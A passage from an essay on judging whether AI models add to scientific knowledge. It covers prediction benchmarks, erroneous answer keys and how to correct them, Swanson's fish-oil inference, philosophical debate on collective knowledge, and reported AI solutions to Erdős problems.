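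Fifteen models averaged 81.4%, and 171 neuroscientists averaged 63.4%. The human score rose to 66.2% when counting only the fifth of answers for which the neuroscientists rated their expertise on the question highest. If a test-taker knows some answers and guesses the rest with a 50% chance of being right, a score of s means they know a share 2s − 1 of the answers. On that assumption, the share known is about 63% for the models, 27% for the neuroscientists and 32% for the neuroscientists in the high-expertise subset.

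The human baseline consists of working neuroscientists answering from memory. Luo and colleagues recruited them through social media and a newsletter. They had ten years' experience on average, but some were doctoral students. Each person judged only nine abstracts, drawn from across neuroscience. A specialist with a day to read the related papers might do much better.

The result would mean little if the models had already seen the abstracts in training. Luo and colleagues therefore looked for text that a model predicted easily but an ordinary compression program compressed poorly, a sign of memorisation. The Gettysburg Address showed this sign and the BrainBench abstracts did not. But this check is weak, because it barely distinguished scientific articles known to be in a model's training data from articles known to be absent. The models also did no better on papers from early 2023, which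 were more likely to have circulated before the models' training ended. In the most convincing check, a small model trained from scratch on published neuroscience, without the test abstracts or any preprints, also beat the experts.

Later work supports the main result. In *Probability Consistency in Large Language Models* (2025), versions of GPT-2 trained on neuroscience papers matched or beat the experts, whether the text ran forwards or backwards. *Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024) reports the same success with reversed text and concludes that language models are general pattern learners that don't need language in the order people use it.

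The experts still have some knowledge that the models lack. Luo and colleagues report that combining human and model judgements on BrainBench works better than using either alone, and that people and models found different items difficult. *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* studies such combinations using 100 further items that GPT-4 wrote. The models' lead was smaller on these items but still clear.

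Predicting a result is much harder without two versions to choose from. For *SciPredict*, Sehwag, Lau and colleagues (2026) wrote 405 questions about physics, chemistry and biology experiments published after March 2025. Some were multiple choice, while others required a number or a description. Models scored between 14% and 26%, and experts scored about 20%. The experts were much better than the models at recognising which results they could predict. Their accuracy rose from about 5% on the results they considered least predictable to about 80% on those they considered most predictable, while the models' accuracy stayed near 20% whatever rating they gave. The scores are out of date because newer models have replaced those tested, which included GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. But the experiment shows that a large lead on BrainBench does not guarantee a similar lead in forecasting from scratch.

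### What a correct prediction shows

The small model trained from scratch had learned only from earlier papers, so whatever it used to predict the new results was already in them, perhaps as a regularity that no single paper states. For example, thousands of studies might together suggest that damage to one brain region usually impairs a certain kind of memory, and a model could apply this to a new experiment. BrainBench is therefore good evidence that the literature contains more than individual experts can use, but it is not evidence that the models knew something the literature lacked.

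The regularity might also lie more in what gets published than in how brains work. BrainBench's answer key consists of the results that papers reported, and some of those are flukes that later studies fail to reproduce. On a fluke, a model that had learned what neuroscientists tend to find and journals tend to publish would gain a mark, just as Model M did by predicting the majority, while a model that had learned how brains work would lose one for rejecting the result. Evaluators could separate these explanations by scoring the models on studies that other laboratories have repeated on a larger scale, using both the original results and the repeats as answer keys. If the models agree more with the repeats where the two differ, they have probably learned something about brains.

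Even a reliable predictor doesn't replace the experiment. A model that is right 81% of the time is wrong on nearly one abstract in five, and its choice is a reason to expect a result, not proof of it. Luo and colleagues suggest that scientists might come to see a result as incremental if a model had confidently predicted it. By the same reasoning, the most interesting results are those that contradict a model's confident prediction, because either the model or the study is wrong.

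### A physics test that exposed its authors' mistakes

Physicists can often settle a disagreement by redoing the calculation. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) contains 50 research problems with previously unpublished answers, each from a specialist in the subject. Contributors often took a calculation from one of their recent papers and changed it enough that nobody could guess the new answer from the old one. One problem moves a calculation from five-dimensional to four-dimensional spacetime, which took one of the original paper's authors about a day.

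GPT-6 Astra, with web search and the ability to write and run programs, solved 49 of the 50 at an average cost of under $3 each. The first count was lower because several of its correct answers differed from the original key and were marked wrong. When Chandra and colleagues consulted the specialists who wrote the key, they found subtle errors in the specialists' own solutions. In every case, the corrected solution agreed with the model's answer.

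Chandra and colleagues conclude that the best models now match world experts at calculation, even in specialised fields. The results make this very plausible, but there is no human score to compare with the model's 98%, which comes from a single run. The researchers estimate that a typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less, but no second group of experts took the test. The contributors' first answers are a poor substitute for a human score, because many contributors started from their own earlier calculations and some had help from AI.

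The review began only when a model disagreed with the key, so it couldn't catch a mistake they shared. Two people or systems rarely reach the same wrong decimal by chance, but they can if they rely on the same source. On the spacetime problem, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 both took formulas from the five-dimensional paper without adapting them. A contributor who made the same mistake would have produced a key that agreed with the models' answers.

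Wrong answer keys are common in this field. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026) closely reviewed 99 HLE physics questions and found that 16 of the official answers were incorrect or physically impossible. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026), physicists investigated 308 apparent errors on six physics tests and found that only 19 were the model's fault. Another 194 came from flawed questions or official answers, and in 95 the grading program had rejected a correct answer. One program gave no credit for P/(3√6) because the key had √6P/18, which is the same quantity.

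A model's score can rise sharply after such a review partly because of how the reviewers chose which questions to check. GPT-5.6-Sol's score on HLE's physics questions rose from 47.3% to 78.7% after Ansari and colleagues removed 86 flawed questions from the original 202, leaving 116. They had looked for flaws only among questions that the model had failed on every attempt in a separate run, so flawed questions that it happened to pass stayed in the test. The first score corresponds to about 95.5 correct answers, which would be 82% of 116, so removing questions could by itself account for the whole rise.

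The result for CMT-Benchmark, a test of condensed matter theory, is more convincing because the physicists examined all 50 questions, regardless of the model's answers. They repaired 29 and dropped only one. GPT-5.6-Sol's score rose from 61.0% to 87.2%.

### Settling disputed answers

An evaluator who suspects that the key is wrong can use the following procedure, ideally writing down the rules before seeing any scores:

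1. Collect the disputed questions. These include every question on which the model disagrees with the key, and every question on which several human test-takers do. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reports a simple version, in which researchers rechecked exam questions that at most one model had answered correctly and found two wrong answers in the key to a high-school statistics exam.
2. Add a random sample of questions on which the model and the key agree. If reviewers check 60 of these and find no errors, the error rate among all such questions is probably below 5%.
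3. Have new experts review each question blind. They should first try to solve it without seeing any proposed answer, then compare the competing answers in random order, without knowing which came from the model.
4. Have a second expert or team check each question independently, by a different method where possible. Agreement from another AI model is weak support, because the two may have learned from the same text.
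5. Record whether the key, the question, the grading or the model was at fault. Correct the key where the reviewers agree, and keep a list of the questions they can't settle.
6. Rescore the model and all the human test-takers on the corrected key.

When some of a test's questions can't be settled, the results should give the model's score as a range, not just its score on the settled questions. Suppose a model gets 80% of the settled questions right and 28% of the test remains uncertain, as in HLE. Its score on the whole test could be anywhere from about 58%, if all its answers to the uncertain questions are wrong, to about 86%, if they are all right.

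Evaluators often rescore the model against the corrected key but not the humans. Suppose a model and an expert each score 80 out of 100, and reviewers find that the key was wrong on ten questions that both had answered correctly. The true scores are 90 each, but an evaluator who corrects only the model's score will report a ten-point lead. Rescoring can also lower the human scores. When reviewers correct the key for scans 8, 9 and 10 in the earlier example, each labeller gains one mark and loses two, while Model T rises from last place to first.

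Evaluators should keep each person's answers as well as the average score, so that they can rescore people. If only the people who wrote the key have attempted the questions, as in TheoPhysEval, evaluators who want a human baseline need to recruit other specialists and give each of them a few days with the problems in their own field.

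## What counts as adding to the recorded literature

Correcting an answer key makes a test fairer, but a test can only ask questions that somebody is able to mark. To find out whether a model has added to what humanity knows, an evaluator has to compare its answer with the recorded literature. A fact can relate to that literature in four ways:

- A stated fact is in print, and people in the field know it.
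- A forgotten fact is in print, but nobody alive remembers it.
- An implied fact follows from separate publications that nobody has put together.
- A new fact needs an observation that nobody has made or an idea that nobody has had.

Gregor Mendel reported his experiments on heredity in peas in 1865 and published them the next year, but biologists largely ignored them until the turn of the century, when several rediscovered them almost simultaneously (Bawden, 2004, *Forgotten and Undiscovered Knowledge*). A machine that had read every journal by 1890 and explained Mendel's results would have astonished most biologists without adding anything to the recorded literature. Facts can also drop out of the literature altogether. Bawden describes a study of searches for chemical hazards in which one important piece of information turned up only in an outdated printed reference book, which had survived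 largely by chance.

A model that only pools what people have written can supply stated facts through denoising and selection, and implied facts through composition. Forgotten facts are harder for it to supply. At a low temperature, a model gives the answer that appears most often in its sources, so in 1890 it would have repeated the common view that offspring blend their parents' traits instead of the findings in Mendel's one paper. A model that can search old journals has a better chance, because it can find a single paper no matter how many others disagree with it.

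By definition, pooling can't supply a new fact. A model may discover one in other ways, such as by training against an automatic check, or by finding a pattern in records that people kept but didn't understand, as the retinal network did.

Stated and forgotten facts are not additions, and new facts are. The arguments are about implied facts.

### Fish oil and Raynaud's syndrome

In Raynaud's syndrome, small blood vessels in the fingers and toes close up in the cold and cut off the blood supply. In 1986 Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, proposed that fish oil might help. He had run no experiment. *EpiphaNet*, a paper about a later tool for making such discoveries, describes how he found the connection, and Swanson's own papers supply the rest:

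1. Swanson searched the medical literature on Raynaud's and found a few reports that patients had unusually thick blood and stiff red blood cells.
2. He then searched for articles about these properties of blood whose titles did not mention Raynaud's. Some reported that fish oil in the diet made blood thinner and red cells more flexible.
3. He checked whether anyone had connected the two subjects. Swanson (1987), in *Two medical literatures that are logically but not bibliographically connected*, compared 25 articles on fish oil's effects on blood with 34 on how similar changes might relieve Raynaud's. There were virtually no references from either group to the other, and the articles that other researchers cited together gave no clue to the link.
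4. He published the conclusion that fish oil might benefit people with Raynaud's, which nobody had put in print before.

Swanson called this kind of conclusion "undiscovered public knowledge". A decade later, Swanson and Smalheiser wrote in *Undiscovered Public Knowledge* that they were looking for "scientifically-useful information implicit in the public record, but not previously made explicit". They looked for two bodies of literature that are complementary, meaning they reveal something together that neither reveals alone, and noninteractive, meaning they don't cite each other and nobody cites them together. They accepted that somebody may have had the same idea privately, since they could only check what people had printed.

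Such knowledge can take forms other than a conclusion no one has drawn. Davies (1989), in *The Creation of New Knowledge by Information Retrieval and Classification*, lists four: an overlooked refutation of a hypothesis, several weak tests that together amount to good evidence, a solution to a similar problem in another field, and an unnoticed correlation.

The first clinical trial seemed to confirm Swanson's idea. In *Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon* (1989), DiGiacomo, Kremer and Shah gave 32 patients 12 daily capsules of either fish oil or olive oil, without telling them which. The researchers then cooled the patients' hands and timed how long it took for blood to stop flowing in a finger. In the fish-oil group, the median time rose from 31.3 to 46.5 minutes after six weeks. In *Verification of Results That Logically Related Noninteractive Literatures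 Are Potential Sources* (1989), Swanson presented an early report of the trial as support for his method.

The evidence was weaker than that suggests. Fish oil helped only patients with primary Raynaud's, the form that occurs without another disease. In that group, the researchers could no longer bring on an attack in five of the 11 patients who took fish oil and one of the nine who took olive oil. They report a p-value of 0.05 for this difference. But an exact calculation from the four counts gives a 12% chance of a result at least this favourable to fish oil if it had no effect.

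Later work did little to strengthen the case. Wren (2004), in *Extending the mutual information measure to rank inferred literature relationships*, searched for papers on the link and found only five. Three, including Swanson's own, were about mining texts for discoveries, and one was the 1989 trial. The fifth found no significant effect in patients whose Raynaud's was one symptom of a rare blood disorder. *The efficacy of complementary and alternative medicine in the treatment of Raynaud's* (2009) combined three trials of essential fatty acids and found no significant benefit. That review also covered treatments such as acupuncture and lasers, and most of its 20 trials were of poor quality.

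Swanson's two literatures supported a weaker conclusion than the nickel example did. Ben knew the shrub guaranteed nickel, so once Ana reported the shrub, it was certain that nickel was there. Fish oil thins the blood, and thick blood accompanies Raynaud's, but it doesn't follow that fish oil relieves Raynaud's. The effect might be too small, or thick blood might be a symptom rather than a cause. Swanson and Smalheiser say the aim is to point out a link worth investigating, not to prove it.

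An indirect connection between published findings can conflict with other evidence. Clinical evidence suggested that the painkiller indomethacin might protect people against Alzheimer's disease, but Swanson and Smalheiser found an indirect connection, apparently unreported, suggesting that the drug might make patients' thinking worse. Only research on patients could show whether the benefit or the harm was greater.

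Their best-supported prediction was that a lack of magnesium might contribute to migraine. Swanson inferred this in 1988 from 11 indirect connections. By 1996, more than 12 research groups had reported either low magnesium in people with migraine or improvement when they took it. Swanson had added a hypothesis worth testing, for which medical researchers supplied the evidence.

### Whether science can know what no scientist knows

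Swanson and Smalheiser took their idea of knowledge from the philosopher Karl Popper. Irzik (1995) explains in *Popper's epistemology and world three* that Popper separated subjective knowledge, which is a state of somebody's mind, from objective knowledge, which consists of problems, theories and arguments themselves. People create objective knowledge, but it can have consequences that none of them has noticed. The link between fish oil and Raynaud's could therefore be both public and undiscovered, because its parts were public but nobody had found what they implied.

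The library theorist Patrick Wilson took a similar view of forgotten facts in *Public Knowledge, Private Ignorance* (1977). He argued that public knowledge leaves out much of what individuals know, because they never publish it, but can include a discovery made a century ago even if nobody alive has looked at the record. He also warned that making documents available isn't enough to make the knowledge in them available, because people still have to find the right documents, understand them and work out how they apply. He predicted that instant access to every document in the world would barely improve most decisions.

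The philosopher Alexander Bird goes further and treats the scientific community as something that can itself know things, a question he takes up in *When is There a Group that Knows?*. Povich explains Bird's view in *Social Knowledge and Supervenience Revisited* with two imaginary scientists. Dr Q. makes a discovery, tells nobody and dies, so the scientific community never knows it. Dr N. publishes a discovery in a reputable journal and dies, and everyone forgets it, but in Bird's view the community still knows it.

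According to Povich, this kind of knowledge requires a claim to be true and accessible to the scientists who might need it. The community must also produce claims as its normal output, have ways of filtering out false ones, such as peer review, and use the results in its actions or in further research.

Jennifer Lackey, another philosopher, rejects Bird's conclusion about Dr N. for three reasons:

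- Knowledge should make it rational to act. If regulators who had never heard of Dr N.'s result approved a drug that depended on it, they would be right only by luck.
- Scientists might come to believe the opposite of what Dr N. found, and teach it and act on it. Lackey argues that this belief would undermine the community's supposed knowledge.
- A person with an unopened letter on the desk, containing a friend's confession to a crime, does not yet know about the crime. The person is only in a position to know. Lackey thinks the community stands in the same relation to Dr N.'s article.

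Povich answers the first objection by saying that regulators who had never heard of the result would merely be acting in line with it, whereas a community acts on a result when its publication helps cause the decision. Povich imagines an automated system that finds Dr N.'s article, checks its statistics and passes the result to another system, which recommends a drug. If officials approved the drug on that recommendation, the community would have acted on the result without anyone being aware of it. On the second objection, Povich argues that because the article is true, reliable and easy to find, it may count against the popular belief. As for the letter, Povich thinks a better comparison is a memory that a person has but isn't thinking about.

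Lackey later gave the example of a United Nations population commission. Its 47 members each enter data into a computer, which works out that a birth rate is rising and sends the result to a newspaper before anyone has seen it. Lackey denies that the commission knows the result, because its members would vote on a related budget without taking it into account. Hiller and Randall (2022), in *Epistemic Structure in Non-Summative Social Knowledge*, reply that a sudden vote is the wrong way to draw on what the commission knows. The members could instead agree in advance to let the computer's result decide the vote.

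Lackey's letter is persuasive about the ordinary meaning of "know". Few people would say that biology knew Mendel's results in 1890. But the disagreement doesn't affect the baseline, because everyone involved accepts that Dr N.'s result is in print. If a model restates that result, living people learn something they did not know, but the model adds nothing to the recorded literature. "Nobody alive knew this" and "this was not in the literature" are separate claims, and a developer should say which one the evidence supports.

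Bird devised these conditions for published results like Dr N.'s. They credit science even with results that have been forgotten, but they seem to leave out implied conclusions that nobody has drawn. Before 1986, for example, reviewers had checked the separate findings which together imply that fish oil might help with Raynaud's, but no reviewer had checked that claim and no journal had published it.

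### If everything deducible were already known

If the baseline is distributed knowledge, which includes everything that follows from what a group's members know, then no proof adds anything new, not even the disproof of Erdős's conjecture.

Suppose someone multiplies two secret 300-digit primes, publishes the product and destroys the primes. Anyone who can divide has all the information needed to recover them by trying every possible divisor, but nobody could finish that search in the lifetime of the universe. It would be odd to say that humanity already knew the two primes, especially since some encryption has relied on people being unable to recover such numbers.

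A second difficulty is that the literature contains errors. *Patrick Wilson* (White, 2019) reports that Wilson thought libraries contain at least as much misinformation as information. The logic assumes that whatever a person knows is true, so two people's knowledge can't conflict, but publications often do. Suppose one article reports that a drug raises blood pressure and another reports that it does not. Striking out every situation that either article rules out leaves none, so every statement counts as following from the literature, including false ones. Someone therefore has to decide which published claims to believe before working out what follows from them.

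Whether a conclusion adds to the literature should depend on how much effort it takes to reach it from the printed facts. If a competent reader would draw it at once from sources that people normally read together, it is already part of the literature, even if nobody has written that exact sentence. For example, a paper that lists the weights of ten mice has in effect recorded their average, so calculating the average is not a discovery. If specialists with those sources had failed to draw the conclusion for years, or would need a long search to find it, stating and supporting it is an addition.

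Gowers's measure of a proof's difficulty, 2^k + t, can help with borderline cases. Here k reflects the hints needed and t the time the work takes with them. Calculating the average weight of the mice needs no hints and takes a minute. The fish-oil hypothesis needed at least the hint to look for something in the diet that thins the blood, after which an afternoon in a library might have been enough. A hard proof may need both many hints and months of work. The measure doesn't determine what counts as an addition, but it lets an evaluator say how large an addition is.

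### When combining studies adds something

Aggregating what people wrote adds nothing when it only pools stated facts, such as those GPT-2 pooled from the simulated experts, but it can add something when the findings bear on each other, as in meta-analysis. The common argument against crediting language models with discoveries, that they only aggregate, is therefore much weaker for such findings.

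A meta-analysis combines the results of several studies of the same question. In the simplest version, each study i gives an estimate x_i with standard error s_i, and the combined estimate weights the more precise studies more heavily:

combined estimate = Σ (x_i / s_i²) / Σ (1 / s_i²), with standard error 1 / √Σ (1 / s_i²).

Suppose four small trials each find that a treatment delays attacks by 6 minutes, with a standard error of 4 minutes. Each estimate is 1.5 standard errors from zero. A treatment with no effect would produce a gap at least that large, in either direction, about 13% of the time, so all four papers report no significant benefit. The combined estimate is still 6 minutes, but its standard error is only 2 minutes. Chance alone would produce such a result about 0.3% of the time. Davies describes this form of hidden knowledge as the cumulative evidence of weak, independent tests.

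Combining the four trials uses the same mathematics as denoising, but it produces a new conclusion. When 11 labellers vote on a question, several of them have usually written down the right answer already, and the vote only picks it out. The person who combines the trials concludes, with good support, that the treatment works, which none of the trials had concluded. Medical journals publish such conclusions as research.

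The example also shows how pooling text differs from pooling evidence. A model that repeats the most common conclusion in its training text would produce the answer that the treatment doesn't work, because all four papers reported no significant benefit. To do better, it would have to extract the estimates and standard errors and calculate the combined result. A model that did this correctly would deserve as much credit as a person who did it.

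Deciding between studies that disagree takes more judgement. Wilson observed that a second source adds only some confirmation if it agrees with the first, but if it disagrees, the reader also has to compare the two and decide which to believe. That means asking whether the studies measured the same thing in similar patients, whether one was badly run, and whether journals turned down other trials that found nothing. The formula can't answer these questions, and careless answers can make a wrong conclusion look precise. For example, the 2009 review of treatments for Raynaud's could combine only the trials that existed, so its finding of no significant benefit from fatty acids is weak evidence that they have no effect.

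A meta-analysis adds no observations. Defining "new" as new data would exclude both Swanson's work and the combined analysis of the trials, but it would also exclude every mathematical proof and much of theoretical physics. It is more useful to record whether a model has added an observation, a supported conclusion or an untested hypothesis than to argue over whether the addition deserves the word "discovery".

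### A hypothesis about how DNA spreads between bacteria

In early 2025 Google introduced AI co-scientist, a system in which several agents built on its Gemini 2.0 model propose, criticise and rank hypotheses. José Penadés, Tiago Costa and colleagues at Imperial College London tried it on a question whose answer they had already found in the laboratory but not yet published.

The question concerned cf-PICIs, stretches of DNA in bacterial chromosomes that use phages, the viruses that infect bacteria, to spread. Many phages have a head that holds their DNA and a tail that attaches to a bacterium. The tail largely determines which bacteria the phage can enter, and most phages can enter only a narrow range. Yet the same cf-PICIs turn up in different species of bacteria, and the researchers wanted to know how.

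After years of work, the laboratory concluded that a cf-PICI builds its own head and can attach tails from different phages, including phages that infect other species. This lets the same piece of DNA enter many kinds of bacteria. AI co-scientist produced five hypotheses in two days and ranked this one first.

Much of the answer had already been published. A 2023 paper by the same group, which the system had access to, showed that cf-PICIs make their own heads and take only tails from phages. New Scientist reported that the group had assumed at the time that the tails came only from phages infecting the same cell. The group later found that cf-PICIs could also use tails from outside the cell. Penadés told the magazine that everything had already been published in separate pieces and that the system had put them together.

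By that account, the hypothesis was an implied fact, much like Swanson's. The missing step was to suppose that the tails could come from a wider range of phages than the group had assumed. The system may have rejected that assumption by reasoning, or it may never have acquired it. Either way, it proposed something that the laboratory knew but that was not yet in the recorded literature. Like Dr Q. while still alive, the researchers had a result that colleagues elsewhere could not read.

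It is harder to say how much credit the system should get for the ranking. A biologist who wrote down the same five hypotheses and picked one at random would have been right one time in five. The researchers also gave the system what amounts to a generous hint, in Gowers's sense, by asking a precise question and supplying the most relevant paper. But they had the same question and paper themselves, and needed experiments to find the answer. A fairer test would ask the system to predict many unpublished results from different laboratories, and compare how often its first hypothesis was correct with how often specialists outside those laboratories were correct.

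The hypothesis was only a good reason to investigate until the researchers showed in the laboratory that cf-PICIs use tails from different phages, something the system could not do.

### Patel's question

If so much is implied by what people have already published, models that have read most of it should have made many discoveries. In 2023 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, why this hadn't happened. Marginal Revolution's *Dwarkesh’s Question* quotes the question in full. Patel pointed out that models had memorised almost all human knowledge without making a single new connection that led to a discovery. Patel suggested that a moderately intelligent person who had memorised as much would notice that two things caused the same symptom and see a cure.

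Amodei replied that the models knew a great deal but were not yet quite skilled enough to put it together, and that this was about to change. The post on Marginal Revolution, an economics blog, recalls a different answer from the same year, which was that the models had probably made such connections but nobody had asked them. According to the post, this had since become less clear, and Patel had received no good answers.

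The writer Gwern Branwen offered a third explanation in a 2025 essay, *LLM Daydreaming*. People's minds wander, and they sometimes notice a connection while thinking about something else, whereas a language model normally works only on the question it is given. Branwen proposed having a model repeatedly look for links between two ideas chosen at random, and keeping only the links that a second model judged interesting.

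There is some evidence for each answer. The experiments on composition support Amodei's, because the small model knew the individual facts almost perfectly but still usually failed to combine them. But Wren's figures suggest that the number of possible connections is an obstacle for any reader, however skilled. Wren's program searched 12.9 million records in a medical database for 112,805 genes, drugs, diseases and other terms. About 10.9 million pairs of terms appeared together in at least one record, and more than 6 billion pairs never did. Because a few terms are connected to a very large number of others, most terms are indirectly linked to most of the rest. Wren concluded that implied connections are easy to find but that it is hard to tell which ones are informative.

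Suppose one in a million of those 6 billion pairs points to a useful discovery, about 6,000 in all, and a model recognises every one of them while wrongly approving only one in a thousand of the rest. It would produce about 6 million false leads, and a researcher who tested its suggestions at random would have to try about a thousand to find a good one. When Wren ranked the terms related to Raynaud's by how many connections they shared with it, fish oil came 1,025th. A ranking designed to favour more specific connections put it 1,512th.

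Swanson had the same difficulty and relied on judgement. He and Smalheiser later wrote Arrowsmith, a program that listed the words shared by the titles in two medical literatures, leaving out about 5,000 uninformative ones. A person still had to choose the subject, read the articles and decide whether a link made medical sense. Gordon and Lindsay (1996), in *Toward discovery support systems*, reproduced the fish-oil discovery while developing computer-based search methods, but they already knew which connection they hoped to find.

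Patel's comparison with a person is also untested, because nobody has ever memorised that much. The articles on fish oil and on Raynaud's were in ordinary medical libraries, and thousands of intelligent people had read one group or the other. Someone who had read both might have made the connection at once or might have missed it.

The question's premise is now out of date. AI co-scientist's hypothesis was a connection of roughly the kind Patel had in mind, although the laboratory had made it first, and by 2026 an OpenAI model had disproved Erdős's conjecture, which no mathematician had done. Progress came more easily in mathematics partly because a proof can settle a question as soon as someone checks it. If a model proposed a new treatment for Raynaud's, doctors would still have to recruit patients to test it. More than twenty years after Swanson suggested fish oil, trials had not settled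 whether it works.

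## Checking a claimed discovery against earlier work

A correct proof may have been published decades ago even if it is new to everyone who checks it. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, a manager at OpenAI, announced on social media that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems". Erdős posed these problems in papers scattered over several decades, and Bloom's website lists more than a thousand of them, each marked as open or solved.

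GPT-5 had found the solutions in other people's papers. The Decoder reported that Bloom called the announcement "a dramatic misinterpretation" and explained that "open" on the site means only that Bloom doesn't know of a solution. OpenAI's researchers deleted most of their posts and admitted the mistake.

A fuller account appeared a month later in Bubeck, Coester and colleagues (2025), *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5*. They explain that in practice "open" means roughly that at least one professional mathematician has looked online for a published solution and found none. At the end of October 2025, 685 of the site's 1,105 problems were open in this sense. The researchers gave GPT-5 a link to each open problem, or a screenshot of it, and told it to search for a solution despite the label. It found published solutions to ten problems and notable partial results on ten more.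 They saw no invented references.

Three of the problems show why mathematicians had missed the answers:

- Problem 339 comes from a 100-page paper that poses many other questions and has about 700 citations. A person would have had to sort through those citations to find the few that mattered.
- Problem 515 asks about a certain integral. The 1984 paper that settles it proves a more general theorem in different vocabulary, and mentions neither Erdős nor the problem.
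- The answer to problem 1043 is a brief remark between two theorems in a 1961 paper, and most of the work behind it is in an earlier paper in German. Even the published review of the 1961 paper overlooked the remark.

Like Mendel's results in 1890, these answers had been published but were not being used. Finding them was valuable, since mathematicians sometimes spend months on questions that somebody has already settled, but it added nothing to the literature. The partial result on problem 750 came slightly closer to adding something. The problem asks for a large set of points in a network with no links between them. GPT-5 found a paper showing that part of the network contains nearly all the points and can be divided into two sides, with no links inside either side. It then deduced that the larger side must contain nearly half the points, which was enough for the partial result. This was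 an implied fact, but it was so easy to deduce that any reader who had both the paper and the problem would probably have seen it.

### From 700 problems to four apparently new answers

*Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger study that researchers at Google DeepMind ran in December 2025. Their system, Aletheia, is a research agent built on Gemini Deep Think that writes a proof in ordinary language and then checks it. It spent a week on the 700 problems the site listed as open at the time.

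| Stage | Number remaining |
|---|---|
| Problems attempted | 700 |
| Answers that Aletheia's own checker considered possibly correct | 212 |
| Answers that mathematicians could clearly grade as right or wrong | 200 |
| Technically correct answers | 63 |
| Correct answers to the question Erdős meant to ask | 13 |
| Apparently new answers | 4 |

Fifty of the 63 correct answers proved something that Erdős had not intended, often something trivial. Usually Aletheia had misread a technical term because nobody had given it the site's conventions. In other cases, the site had copied the problem incorrectly or Erdős had misstated it. Aletheia found a correct, non-trivial solution to problem 75 exactly as Erdős had printed it, but outside experts then explained that the printed version was flawed.

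Feng and colleagues sorted the remaining 13 answers into four categories:

| Category | What Aletheia did | Problems |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous resolution | Found what seems to be the first solution | 652, 1051 |
| Partial AI solution | Found what seems to be the first solution to one part of a problem | 654, 1040 |
| Independent rediscovery | Worked out a solution that people later found in print | 397, 659, 935, 1089 |
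| Literature identification | Found that somebody had already published a solution | 333, 591, 705, 992, 1105 |

Only answers in the first two categories count as new. They hold four answers, down from nine at one stage. The number fell as the team searched the literature, and the team's totals fell again when it showed the solutions privately to outside experts, and once more after it published them. Every answer lost was dropped because of earlier work in the literature, and none because of a mathematical mistake. The team had expected checking the proofs to be the hard part, but searching for earlier solutions and establishing what each problem meant took longer.

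The earlier solutions were hard to find because they were minor. A 1981 paper had answered problem 1089 in passing, apparently without its writers knowing that it was an Erdős problem. Problem 397 turned out to be a variant of a question from the 2012 contest that selected China's team for the International Mathematical Olympiad. By then GPT-5.2 Pro, working with a proof-writing system called Aristotle, had also produced the same counterexample as Aletheia. For problem 707, which AI did not solve, the mathematician Marshall Hall had published a counterexample in 1947, decades before Erdős asked the question.

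The four new answers are modest too. The answer to problem 652 follows immediately from published results. The team's experts judged that none of the four would make a research paper on its own, and that some are at the level of student exercises. Problem 1051 is more interesting, because the argument uses a classical technique but doesn't seem to follow any earlier solution, and mathematicians later worked with Aletheia to extend it into a paper. Feng and colleagues call their classification an upper bound on novelty, because people may have found even these answers years ago and thought them too unimportant to publish. They conclude that the problems Aletheia solved had stayed open because they were obscure rather than difficult.

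### Subconscious plagiarism

For the four rediscoveries, the team read Aletheia's logs and confirmed that it had not copied each solution from the paper that contained it. But a model can also learn a proof during pretraining and reproduce it later without any sign of where it came from, which Feng and colleagues call "subconscious plagiarism". Even if a log shows that a model did not open a paper while working on the problem, that paper, or another text that repeats its argument, may have been in the model's training data.

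Bubeck and colleagues describe how two experienced researchers, Venkatesan Guruswami and Parikshit Gopalan, mistook a known result for a new one. They had wondered for years about a question on error-correcting codes, the mathematical schemes that protect data from corruption. When they asked GPT-5, it gave several false arguments and then an elegant proof of one half of the answer. They proved the other half themselves. Then they learned that Noga Alon had published the full result nearly three years earlier, and that GPT-5's proof was identical to his.

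GPT-5 Pro had not cited Alon's paper when asked for a proof, but when asked for background on the question in a new conversation, it gave the answer and named the paper. This suggests a quick check before announcing a discovery: open a new session and ask for earlier work on the question. The check won't always find the source, since a model may have retained an argument without it.

### Problem 728 and the count of new solutions

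In January 2026, problem 728 became the first Erdős problem that mathematicians regarded as fully solved by an AI system working on its own. Kevin Barreto, a mathematics student at Cambridge, operated the system, which combined GPT-5.2 Pro and Aristotle and produced a proof in Lean. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (Sothanaphan, 2026) translates the proof into ordinary mathematics and traces its relation to earlier work.

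The problem asks how far a + b can exceed n while a! × b! still divides n! × (a + b − n)!. The system proved that the excess can be about as large as any chosen multiple of log n, for infinitely many n. Its proof comes down to finding numbers m and k, with k close to a multiple of log m, for which

C(m + k, k) divides C(2m, m),

where C(r, s) is the number of ways to choose s things from r. To check this, the proof counts how often each prime divides the right-hand side. By a 19th-century theorem of Kummer, that number equals the number of carries when m is added to itself in base p. For example, adding 5 to 5 in binary (101 + 101) takes two carries, so the highest power of 2 that divides C(10, 5) = 252 is 2², or 4. The proof then shows that some m produces enough carries for every relevant prime at once.

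Carl Pomerance had already used Kummer's theorem in much the same way. He proved that for any fixed k, the number n + k divides C(2n, n) for almost every n. The proof for problem 728 lets k grow with n and handles a more complicated divisor. Pomerance later extended his method and reached similar results. GPT-5.2 Pro also solved problems 401 and 729 with modified versions of the same argument. The solution to problem 728 was therefore new, but close to what Pomerance had already published.

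The mathematician Terence Tao set up a community wiki to track how AI contributes to these problems. By early February 2026, Feng and colleagues had counted eight full solutions and two partial ones that language models had found on their own and that seemed new. Barreto, who was partly responsible for four of the eight, stresses that their arguments closely follow earlier human ones. The eight include problem 281, for which somebody later found an older solution. The model's argument was different, so it contributed a new proof of a known result.

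The totals have since grown a great deal. Yao, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *OpenFrontiers*, collected 110 research questions in mathematics that were still open at the start of 2026 and for which they had located a solution by the end of September. Forty were Erdős problems. For 55 of the 110, the people who published the solution credited an AI system with the key mathematics. For another 36, they credited people but disclosed some help from AI. The collection is selective, so it can't show what share of all new mathematics comes from AI.

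### Tests that exclude published answers

Evaluators can avoid much of the search through earlier work by choosing problems that have no published answer, either because their authors have kept the solutions private or because nobody has solved them.

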